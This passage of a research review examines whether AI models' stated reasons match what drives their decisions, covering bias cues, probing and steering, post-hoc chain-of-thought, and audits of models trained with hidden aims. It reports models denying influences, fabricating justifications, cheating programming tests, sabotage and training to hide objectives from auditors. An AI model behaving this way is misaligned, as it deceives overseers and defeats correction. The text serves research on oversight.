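| GPT-5.2, triage | Backfired | 2,700 | 16.5% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.2, BBQ | Backfired | 2,400 | 24.6% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek, triage | Backfired | 100 | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.2, triage | Worked as intended | 900 | 31.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.2, BBQ | Worked as intended | 900 | 79.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek, triage | Worked as intended | 5,800 | 62.3% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek, BBQ | Worked as intended | 4,500 | 50.1% | 47.0% |

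In 78 per cent of the backfire trials, the models named the cue but denied that it had influenced them. That figure mostly describes GPT-5.2, which supplied 5,100 of the 5,200 trials. DeepSeek usually reported that the cue had pushed it the other way, but 100 trials are weak evidence of how it behaves in general.

Some of the denials may be true. The researchers identified backfires from the overall rate in a condition, which combines many pairs of groups. If a cue lowers that rate from 50 to 40 per cent, most of the individual choices could have been the same without it. In one reply, GPT-5.2 denied any influence and explained, "I still picked B because it saves more people (3 vs 2)", which could be correct for that pair.

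A rule of saving more people can't explain every choice GPT-5.2 made. In another condition, the user expressed a preference for saving old people, and GPT-5.2's rate of saving the old group fell from 42 to 26 per cent. Every combination of group sizes from one to ten appeared, so the old group was larger in 45 per cent of the comparisons. GPT-5.2 must therefore have saved a smaller group of young people in at least 19 per cent of all comparisons. The shift away from the user's preference persisted when the researchers reworded the cue in ten ways.

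Admitting an effect does not show self-knowledge either, because, as with the planted hints, a model could simply blame every cue.

### What the reasoning traces mention

Blandfort and colleagues examined triage choices in which a model received a cue, reasoned, and then saved the smaller group. When they could identify a main rationale, the reasoning usually cited the cue. The cue also tended to have a larger effect when the reasoning accepted it, and the median effect was zero when the reasoning rejected it. But in some cases the cue had a strong effect even though the reasoning never mentioned it. The reasoning is therefore informative on average but an unreliable guide to any single choice.

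The reasoning also suggests why some cues backfire. After a cue in favour of Americans, a model might save nine Nigerians instead of ten Americans and explain that it wanted to avoid national bias. The cue may have acted as a warning about prejudice, which would also fit the result for the bus-terminal patients. This explanation needs testing too, and it does not account for every backfire. On BBQ, only about 5 per cent of DeepSeek's choices against the cue came with reasoning classified as resistance to discrimination or influence.

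Turning reasoning on made the models less sensitive to some cues and more sensitive to others. On triage, it weakened the effects of emotional appeals, user preferences and role-play by about 65 per cent on average, but more than tripled the effect of worked examples. The models often treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule they were supposed to follow.

### Kohlberg's stages and moral decoupling

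Kasat and colleagues studied the moral language of models without trying to change their choices. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug to save his wife. A language model then assigned each justification to one of the six stages of moral reasoning proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. At the lowest stage, people reason about avoiding punishment. At Stage 4 they appeal to rules and social order, and at Stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles such as universal rights.

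Kasat and colleagues report that 86 per cent of the models' justifications were at Stages 5 or 6, compared with about 20 per cent for people, who are most often at Stage 4. A chart in their paper implies that the models' share was higher, at about 98 per cent. The researchers call this pattern of high-stage justifications "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has given models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it.

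This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Models would get the same high ratings if they really did decide by abstract principles, if famous dilemmas prompted them to write like moral philosophers, or if the judge gave high stages to any polished answer. Kasat and colleagues used three judge models, whose average ratings were similar, but they did not check the ratings against human ones. They acknowledge that the judges had similar training to the models being judged, and that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what that training rewards. As partial evidence for their view, they cite Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that presumably had less moral training, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of the general-purpose Qwen3-32B.

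They also found that each model stayed at about the same stage across dilemmas, and took this as a sign that the models were not reasoning about each one. But a person who consistently applied one principle would show the same pattern, and two Stage 5 arguments can rest on quite different facts.

Comparing justifications with actions is more relevant to operative reasons. Kasat and colleagues classified each choice as breaking or following a rule, and measured how strongly this was associated with the stage of the justification. The association was 0.61 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Some models, notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-stage justifications for actions that the researchers considered more typical of lower stages. They call this mismatch moral decoupling.

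The dilemma can affect both the justification and the action, so an association of 0.61 between them does not show that the justifications influenced the actions. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley problem and followed it in a dilemma about whether a doctor should tell the truth. If the models also used more Stage 6 language in the trolley problem, stage and action would be associated even if neither influenced the other.

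The mismatches are just as hard to interpret. Kohlberg's stages describe how someone argues, not which action they choose. A person can appeal to universal principles to defend stealing the drug, because life matters more than property, or to oppose it, because others may need the drug just as much. Appealing to such principles to support following a rule is therefore not necessarily incoherent. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and propose testing models on cases where the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the logically correct action.

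### The same verdict on different grounds

Models can also agree with people about what is right while giving different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral questions to people and seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each agreed with the human majority on 88 or 89 per cent of the questions.

For some kinds of question, the people and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. In one case, a driver says they don't have to pay cash at a toll booth because the car is stolen. All three human annotators and all the models rejected this excuse, but two annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. The same difference appeared across the questions about excuses. People chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9 per cent), whereas the three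 commercial models chose "morally wrong" most often (57.0 per cent). The models also cited promise-keeping much less than people did.

But people also differ from one another. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists of principles by dividing the number of principles on both lists by the number on at least one. For excuses, the overlap was 0.265 between people and 0.235 between people and models, so two people agreed on principles only slightly more than a person and a model did. The models' emphasis consistently differed from people's, but their moral ideas were not wholly foreign.

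Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found a similar difference in how models judge other people's motives. Five models read about a physician who discovers a colleague's fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models rated the physician's motives and moral character, and Wu and Dreher compared the ratings with those from two published samples of people. This is how reporting the fraud changed the ratings on a six-point scale, compared with keeping quiet:

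| Rating of the physician | People (125 participants) | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Hostile or competitive motives | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of a physician who reported the fraud, but they also suspected more hostile motives and did not see a greater wish to help. The models' descriptions of the physician's motives were more flattering than people's. In four of the five models, hostile motives were also less closely associated with the rating of moral character than in people.

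Neither study shows which grounds produced a verdict. Machidon and colleagues state that the grounds a model selects are not evidence of what caused its answer. In Wu and Dreher's experiment, the motive and character ratings came from the same response, so a favourable character rating might have shaped the motives a model gave. Researchers could test this by adding to the scenario that the physician wants the colleague's job and checking whether the character rating falls.

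The toll-booth case could be tested in the same way. Suppose the driver instead says that the car belongs to a sister. This is still irrelevant to the duty to pay, but it involves no wrongdoing. A model that rejected the first excuse because it was irrelevant should reject this one too, while a model that objected only to the theft would have no reason to.

### Varying the stated reason

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) argues that this search for causes is too demanding for language models. He would judge them by whether they reliably behave well and can give reasons the public can assess, even if those reasons did not produce the decision. He calls such an explanation "sound confabulation". His standard is reasonable when a model only offers an argument and a person makes the decision. It is less suitable for his main example, a driverless public bus. The bus will meet situations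 nobody has tested, and its stated reasons will help people predict what it does there only if those reasons reflect how it decides. GPT-5.2's stated principle sounded respectable in the trolley case even though its choice changed with the victims' gender.

A stronger test would vary the stated reason as well as the cue. GPT-5.2's claim to have picked the group with more people came from a choice between two elderly people and three others, after a cue in favour of the elderly. If the others were young, at least three rules would lead to the same choice. Changing the numbers and the cue separately would distinguish them:

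| Elderly people | Young people | Cue favours | "Save more people" | "Go against the cue" | "Save the young" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Elderly | Young | Young | Young |
| 3 | 2 | Elderly | Elderly | Young | Young |
| 2 | 3 | Young | Young | Elderly | Young |
| 3 | 2 | Young | Elderly | Elderly | Young |

The researchers should run each row many times, add versions with no cue and with an irrelevant sentence, and ask for an explanation in every version. If the model always says it saved more people but often saves the smaller group when the cue changes, its explanation is at best incomplete. Blandfort and colleagues already varied the numbers and the cue, but about eight responses to each version of a comparison were too few to measure small effects on individual pairs.

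Many moral considerations, unlike numbers, are hard to change on their own. If a researcher removes a promise from a story, the listener also loses a reason to rely on the speaker, and less harm may follow if the speaker does nothing. A change in the model's verdict could then be due to the promise, the trust or the harm. To separate these, researchers would need several versions of the story, such as one in which the speaker makes the promise but nobody relies on it.

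## Can the reason be found inside the network?

A researcher may not be able to remove a promise from a story without also removing trust or harm. They can instead leave the story alone and change what the network computes from it. A network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A researcher with access to the network's internals can read the activations behind a decision and overwrite them.

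### Reading, patching and steering

A probe is a small model that predicts some quantity from activations. For a yes-or-no quantity, a common form is

P(yes) = σ(*w* · *h*)

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If a probe can tell whether new patients are severely ill, the activations contain information about severity.

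To find out whether the network uses that information, the investigator has to change it. Patching replaces some activations with those the network produced for a different input, then lets the network finish its computation. Steering adds a direction *v* to the activations, usually the difference between two averages:

*v* = (average *h* when the answer is yes) − (average *h* when it is no)

*h′* = *h* + α*v*

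The number α sets how strong the push is and which way it goes.

A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use to make its decision. Suppose a triage network has only two activations, one for severity and one for insurance, each either 1 or 0. Its output equals the insurance activation. A probe can read severity perfectly from its activation, although severity has no effect on the decision.

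Steering can also mislead. In the hospital's records, every severe patient is insured and every mild one is uninsured, so severe patients have activations (1, 1) and mild ones have (0, 0). The difference, (1, 1), is taken as the "severity" direction. Adding it to a mild, uninsured patient's activations changes the decision to "see first", and the investigator would wrongly conclude that severity was the reason. If the records contained equal numbers of all four kinds of patient, the direction would be (1, 0), and adding it would change nothing. Real networks have thousands of unlabelled activations, so the investigator depends on examples that separate the possible reasons, just as when testing a network from outside.

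A direction may be a poor one to steer even if it plays some part in the decision. *ChainSearch* (2026) uses an artificial reasoning task to make this point about directions that predict whether a model's final answer will be correct.

### Goals and plans in game-playing agents

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes, three measures of distance predicted the agent's choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese.

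About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each laid out roughly like the maze. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely action at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11 per cent. The channels therefore affected the agent mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carried something else.

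Changing one of the 32,768 activations at that layer often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, but the control was only partial. In small mazes without cheese, the agent's average probability per step of heading straight to a chosen square was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those averages, the chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move is only 1.3 or 2.6 per cent. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

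These experiments are strong evidence that the cheese's location was an operative reason, though moving the cheese would have shown that too. They mainly add that the location is represented in a specific part of the network, and that someone can change that representation. They did not locate the agent's attraction to the corner, the unintended goal that an overseer would most want to find.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that plays *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and whose designers gave it no planning procedure. The researchers probed for concepts that would be useful in a plan, studied how plans formed in the activations, and then intervened on the plans to confirm that they affected the agent's behaviour. The plans appeared when the agent began to benefit from extra computation before moving. These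 plans include the agent's later moves, which a saliency map leaves out.

### Answers that precede the reasoning

A language model may make a decision before it writes the text that appears to produce that decision. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained probes to predict each model's final answer from its activations just before it began its chain of thought.

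They report each probe's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
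| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on the task where reasoning helped most. This makes sense, because a model that needs its chain of thought to find the answer can't have the answer beforehand. On logical deduction, the other four models' probes scored between 0.688 and 0.778.

An early answer can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, at most 20 per cent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted misleading reasoning on the anachronism task, 52 to 78 per cent of answers changed, depending on the model.

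The researchers then steered the models along the probe's direction. For every model and task, this flipped answers more often than an equally strong push in a random perpendicular direction. The random pushes also flipped up to about half the answers, as one would expect if they reduced a model to guessing. The difference in flip rates was largest in the bigger models.

Some steered models generated false claims to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues argue that such coherent inventions show that steering changed the answer without destroying the model's ability to reason. That is true of some cases, but in a random sample of 200 steered wrong answers, another language model classified only 47 as valid arguments from false premises. It classified 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more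 like confusion.

The steering also continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no", as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. They could test this by stopping the steering before the final answer.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two reasoning models as they decided whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. Before the models had written any reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 on both sets of tasks. The researchers then steered the models for or against calling a tool. At the strongest setting, with 100 cases for each figure, these shares of decisions flipped:

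| Model | Tasks | From tool to no tool | From no tool to tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect was specific to the original direction. When steering flipped a decision, the model's reasoning often changed to fit the new one. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available function set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it produced an argument that ended in setting the volume to 100. Two judge models classified 58 of Qwen3-4B's flips towards calling a tool on When2Call the same way, and in 53 of these the model had invented facts or intentions to justify the call.

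These results show that a model can rationalise a decision imposed on it. They are weaker evidence that it normally decides before it reasons. Some prompts offered no suitable tool, so a probe could have predicted the decision by detecting a good reason for it rather than the decision itself. The steering also acted throughout the reasoning, not just before it. On When2Call, Qwen3-4B flipped towards a tool in 62 per cent of cases when it reasoned first, but in only 29 per cent when it answered directly. Reasoning should have made little difference if the initial activations had already fixed the decision.

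Early commitment also seems to vary between models and tasks. When Cox and colleagues tried their method on the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, the probes did much worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect.

Even if an overseer found a clear early answer, she would learn when the model decided but not why. If a probe showed that the triage model had chosen the insured patient before it wrote a word, the nurse would know that the paragraph it wrote afterward had not produced the choice, but she still would not know whether the model had used the patient's insurance or fever.

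### Detecting an influence the model leaves out

Researchers can also use probes to look for a particular influence. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three models multiple-choice questions with planted hints and considered only the chains of thought that did not mention the hint. They wanted to separate two kinds of answer that look the same from outside: motivated answers, where the model switches to the hinted option, and aligned answers, where it would have picked that option without the hint.

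At the end of the chain of thought, probes could identify with more than 86 per cent accuracy which option the hint had favoured for Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, although the text never mentioned the hint. In one layer of Qwen-3-8B, on one set of questions, accuracy was 99 per cent at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance in the middle and rose to 95 per cent near the end. Probes could recover the hint just as well when the model didn't follow it, so the late rise in accuracy doesn't show that the model used the hint to settle on an answer.

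Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore trained other probes to tell motivated answers from aligned ones. Probes applied before any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. In a harder test that also included cases where the model would resist the hint, the early probes had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82.

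The comparison favoured the probes, which had learned from thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano had only a description of how the hints worked. A stronger reader might have caught more. A probe could also succeed by detecting that the model would have preferred another option, rather than by detecting the hint's influence. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features cause the behaviour. Such a probe could still be useful as a warning, since it can prompt someone to remove the hint and ask again.

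Other methods translate activations into words. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in a middle layer would affect the last layer, averaged over a large body of text. With this estimate, researchers can convert a middle layer's activations into scores for words, just as the network converts its last layer into a choice of the next word.

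Their system, VERITAS, compares these words in chains of thought that earlier researchers had labelled faithful or unfaithful. In faithful chains, the activations stayed close to words about the context of the task, and words about checking became more prominent later. In unfaithful chains, words about explaining and reporting soon became dominant. A classifier that used such patterns had an average balanced accuracy of 0.749 on Qwen3 and 0.737 on Llama 3.1, where guessing would score 0.5. On Qwen3, a language model that judged only the text averaged about 0.58.

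VERITAS can flag a doubtful chain of thought better than a reader can, but it is wrong about a quarter of the time. Its words mostly describe how the reasoning proceeds and may not include the factor the model left out. Even a revealing word such as "insured" would need to be tested by intervention.

### Probes for moral reasoning

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) applied probes to moral judgements. They had models reason about everyday moral scenarios in four steps. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, according to how much the text drew on duties, consequences, character or one of two kinds of social agreement. The main theory changed at more than half of the transitions between steps.

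The researchers then trained probes to predict this division from the activations of two open models. They measured the error as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so lower is better:

| Model | Best layer (of 81) | Probe's error | Error when guessing from the step alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63 | 0.123 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17 | 0.137 | 0.165 |

The probes did modestly better than the guesses. At the final step, where they were most accurate, they identified the leading theory 63 per cent of the time for Llama and 67 per cent for Qwen.

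These probes read the activations at the end of each step, after the model had written the text that determined the label. They may only have detected what kind of language the model had just used. A model could represent its own talk of duties clearly and still choose for another reason.

Steering did not settle the question. Huang and colleagues computed a steering direction from the difference between chains that kept to one theory and chains that switched. Before steering, the consistent chains were more accurate by 2.8 percentage points in Qwen and 1.3 in Llama. After steering, their advantage grew to 4.0 points in Qwen, but in Llama they were 0.2 points less accurate than the chains that switched. The researchers compressed only the steered models, which could account for part of the change. In a separate estimate, the layers where a push changed the probe's output most were not those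 where the probe identified the theories best.

Such a probe can find only what its labels cover, because it must divide every decision among the five theories the researchers selected. If a model saves young people because it favours the young, no label covers that reason, and the probe will output some mixture of duties, consequences and the other labels. Human annotators largely agreed with the labelling model's classifications of the text, but this shows only that the labels describe the text well.

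### Audits of models with a planted aim

A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for, whereas auditors have to work out what is wrong with a model without being told. To test auditors, researchers plant a hidden aim or quirk in a model and see whether the auditors can identify it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training scored it and to keep this aim secret. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams discovered the aim.

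Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes AI agents that play it repeatedly. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. These figures may be too optimistic, because the researchers had developed the agents on the same game.

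Searching the training data and using tools that examine activations were key to winning. In one investigation, an agent used the activation tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

In a broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

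Three of the tools work from outside. Text completion has the model continue a document instead of a conversation. User sampling has it write the user's next message. Prefilling lets the auditor write the start of the model's reply. In some versions, a second language model helped by producing many varied prompts. These are some of the overall success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate | Change from chat alone (percentage points) |
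|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | – |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

Whether internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. After the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

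Internal tools did help in some cases. In one version of a model that was sceptical about laws to regulate AI, the agent found this scepticism in only 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can often label. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about specific policies. But text completion and prefilling with a helper each succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts without looking inside the model.

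### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

Several tools revealed useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone, but didn't improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents often neglected the tools or used them badly. They didn't try text completion in two thirds of the investigations where it was available. When they used prefilling, they often began the reply with words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper solved much of this problem by generating better prompts automatically.

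Some tools distracted the agents. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time following these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and often investigated possible problems Petri had flagged instead.

Agents also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely produced the answers its tests expected. The sparse autoencoder gave a good clue by highlighting features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A person with more experience of such models might have done better, so these results show how well the tools work for one particular auditor. Anthropic also warns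 that its agents fail in some ways that people would not.

### Planted and natural faults

When researchers plant a behaviour in a network, they can score an audit against a known answer, but a planted behaviour may also be easier to find than one that develops by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour alters a small and readable part of the network's activations. Faults that emerge from ordinary training may be spread more widely.

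The way a behaviour is planted can also make it easier for a particular tool to find. Text completion with a helper found 86.6 per cent of the behaviours in models that were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. The tool works by having a model continue documents, so it may have recovered the training material. Similarly, user sampling exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, because the model wrote user messages in which the users claimed to work there. A fault that nobody planted may not leave similar traces for an auditor to find.

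Real models may also have several faults, and nobody knows how many. Even the models in *AuditBench* had quirks from their original training besides the planted ones, which made it harder to tell whether an auditor had succeeded.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's pre-release auditing procedure. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the sabotaging models had not learned to hide what they were doing, and two harmless models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was only 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession, so an auditor who found nothing wrong with such a model would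 have little reason to trust it.

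## Do explanations help people notice that an agent is wrong?

A nurse who doubts a triage decision usually has only the explanation the system shows her and a few minutes to read it, with no auditing agent or access to the network's activations. Only experiments on people can show whether that explanation helps her notice a mistake.

### Four outcomes

These experiments measure different things. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers too often judge an explanation by how well people say they understand it, when they should test what people can do with it. It helps to separate four outcomes:

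- **Satisfaction:** People rate how clear, useful or convincing the explanation is.
- **Next action:** People predict what the agent will do next.
- **Goal:** People say what the agent is trying to achieve.
- **Fault:** People decide whether something is wrong with the agent, or find out what it is.

An explanation can reassure people and help them predict an agent's choices without showing them how it decides or helping them notice that it is wrong. Suppose the hospital tells its nurses that the triage agent sees the most severe patients first, when the agent actually follows a different rule that leads to the same choices for every kind of patient in the records. The nurses would probably find the explanation clear and reassuring, and it would let them predict the agent's choices for all those patients. But they would be wrong about what the agent is doing and would see nothing to correct.

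Gyevnar and Towers add that the next action can be easy to guess, and that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so predicting one of them reveals little about the goal. To test whether people can identify an agent's goal, researchers need agents whose goals they already know, which they can get by training several agents in the same environment with different rewards.

### Identifying the goal

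Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, did this with *Ms. Pac-Man*. They trained four agents:

- **Eat dots:** The agent earns 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** It earns 1 point for each pill, and 1 for each ghost it eats while the ghosts are blue.
- **Survive:** It earns half a point for every time step it stays alive.
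- **Lose a life:** It loses half a point for every time step it stays alive, so it does best by dying quickly.

The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each person answered four questions about each of four kinds of explanation. Each question showed a game position with an explanation of one agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals that agent was pursuing. Random guesses would be right 25 per cent of the time.

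Two of the four kinds of explanation covered more than the agent's next action. One was a video of what the agent had done in a similar position during training, and the other summarised the agent's expected rewards over the next 40 steps. The other two covered only the next action, one with a sentence describing it and the other with a SARFA saliency map. People rated their confidence in each answer, and later rated from 1 to 5 how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal.

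| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the videos beat guessing for all four goals. The reward summaries beat guessing overall, but mainly because people identified the agent that was trying to die 50.5 per cent of the time. It was the only agent that expected negative rewards. For the other goals, the summaries were little better than guessing. Descriptions of the next action seemed to help people identify the "survive" agent, which they did 46.5 per cent of the time, but they also chose "survive" too often for the other agents.

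People were overconfident. They were confident or very confident in nearly half of their answers about saliency maps, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. With the action descriptions, only 20.8 per cent of the "very confident" answers were right. Confidence was a useful guide to correctness only for the videos, where 40 per cent of the "very confident" answers were still wrong.

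People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation were also a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated the action descriptions almost as highly as the videos, although they were about half as accurate with the descriptions. They rated the reward summaries lowest, although their accuracy with the summaries was the second-highest. A developer who used these ratings to choose between descriptions and summaries would therefore pick the descriptions, even though people were less accurate with them.

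Even with the videos, most people failed to recognize that a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent was trying to die, which is about as faulty as such an agent can be. They identified its goal in 45 of 100 answers, and in another 49 they thought it was hunting ghosts or trying to survive. With saliency maps, their most common answer was that it was eating dots.

SARFA maps helped chess players solve puzzles, but inferring an agent's goal from a map is harder. For every goal in the *Ms. Pac-Man* study, the most common answer among people shown a saliency map was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assumed the agent would look at the same things as a person with that goal.

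The study had no group that saw the game without an explanation, so it cannot show how much each method added. The videos may have done best simply because they let people watch the agent play. Towers and colleagues report that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing. Clearer instructions might have raised the scores. The researchers also report that they included no attention checks and that the agents sometimes did poorly at their own goals.

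### Choosing what to show

If people learn a lot from watching an agent, it matters which moments they see. Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested this in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* with 133 people and three *Ms. Pac-Man* agents. One agent received the standard rewards, one was rewarded only for power pills, and one was penalized heavily for being caught by a ghost.

Each participant watched short clips built around five moments from the agent's play. For some participants, the researchers picked the moments at random. For the others, a program picked moments where the choice of action mattered because the agent's forecasts for its possible actions differed most, and it skipped moments that were too similar. Half of each group also saw saliency maps laid over the clips.

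The carefully chosen moments helped people identify which objects mattered to each agent. When shown without the maps, these moments also helped people pick which of two agents played better. The maps made no significant difference to either task. People who had both the chosen moments and the maps wrote the best descriptions of the agents' strategies, but not by a statistically significant margin.

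Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. One wrote, "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant". Another could not tell whether it was better for an agent to look around the board or to concentrate on a small area. Huber and colleagues think such maps are harder to use for agents than for image classifiers, because the viewer must not only recognise the highlighted object but also work out how it affects play many steps later.

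Pictures of altered situations revealed more about agents' strategies. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to change a game screen just enough for the agent to choose a different action. For example, if an agent avoids the shortest route to a pill but would take it once a ghost is removed from the picture, it is probably avoiding the ghost.

In the study, 81 people tried to identify the object that mattered most to each of three agents. Their average score out of 3 was 0.80 without altered pictures, 1.18 with altered pictures from an older method and 1.65 with those from the new method. But the new pictures did not help people choose the right agent for a task, such as scoring points or staying alive. That choice also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive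 agent can earn more by eating ghosts. People with the new pictures were no more satisfied than people without any, and people with the older ones were less satisfied.

When the researchers gave the new pictures to the three agents, the agents took the intended action in only 46 to 59 per cent of cases, so about half of the pictures were wrong about the agent. People apparently learned something from them anyway, but part of the improvement may also come from how the researchers excluded participants. They recruited 30 people for each group, then dropped seven from the group with the new pictures and none from the group without pictures. One reason for exclusion was not looking at any of the new pictures, which could not apply to people who had none. If the dropped participants were careless, removing them would have raised that group's average.

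Breakdowns of expected reward may work at least as well as altered pictures. According to Huber and colleagues, a study by Septon and colleagues found that the breakdowns helped people reach 60 per cent of the maximum score on a similar test of strategies. The figures were about 50 per cent for the altered pictures and 37 per cent in the saliency study. The three tests differed, so the ranking is only rough. To use breakdowns, designers must build the agent to keep its rewards separate, whereas a picture generator can work with an existing agent.

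### Spurious signals nobody has mentioned

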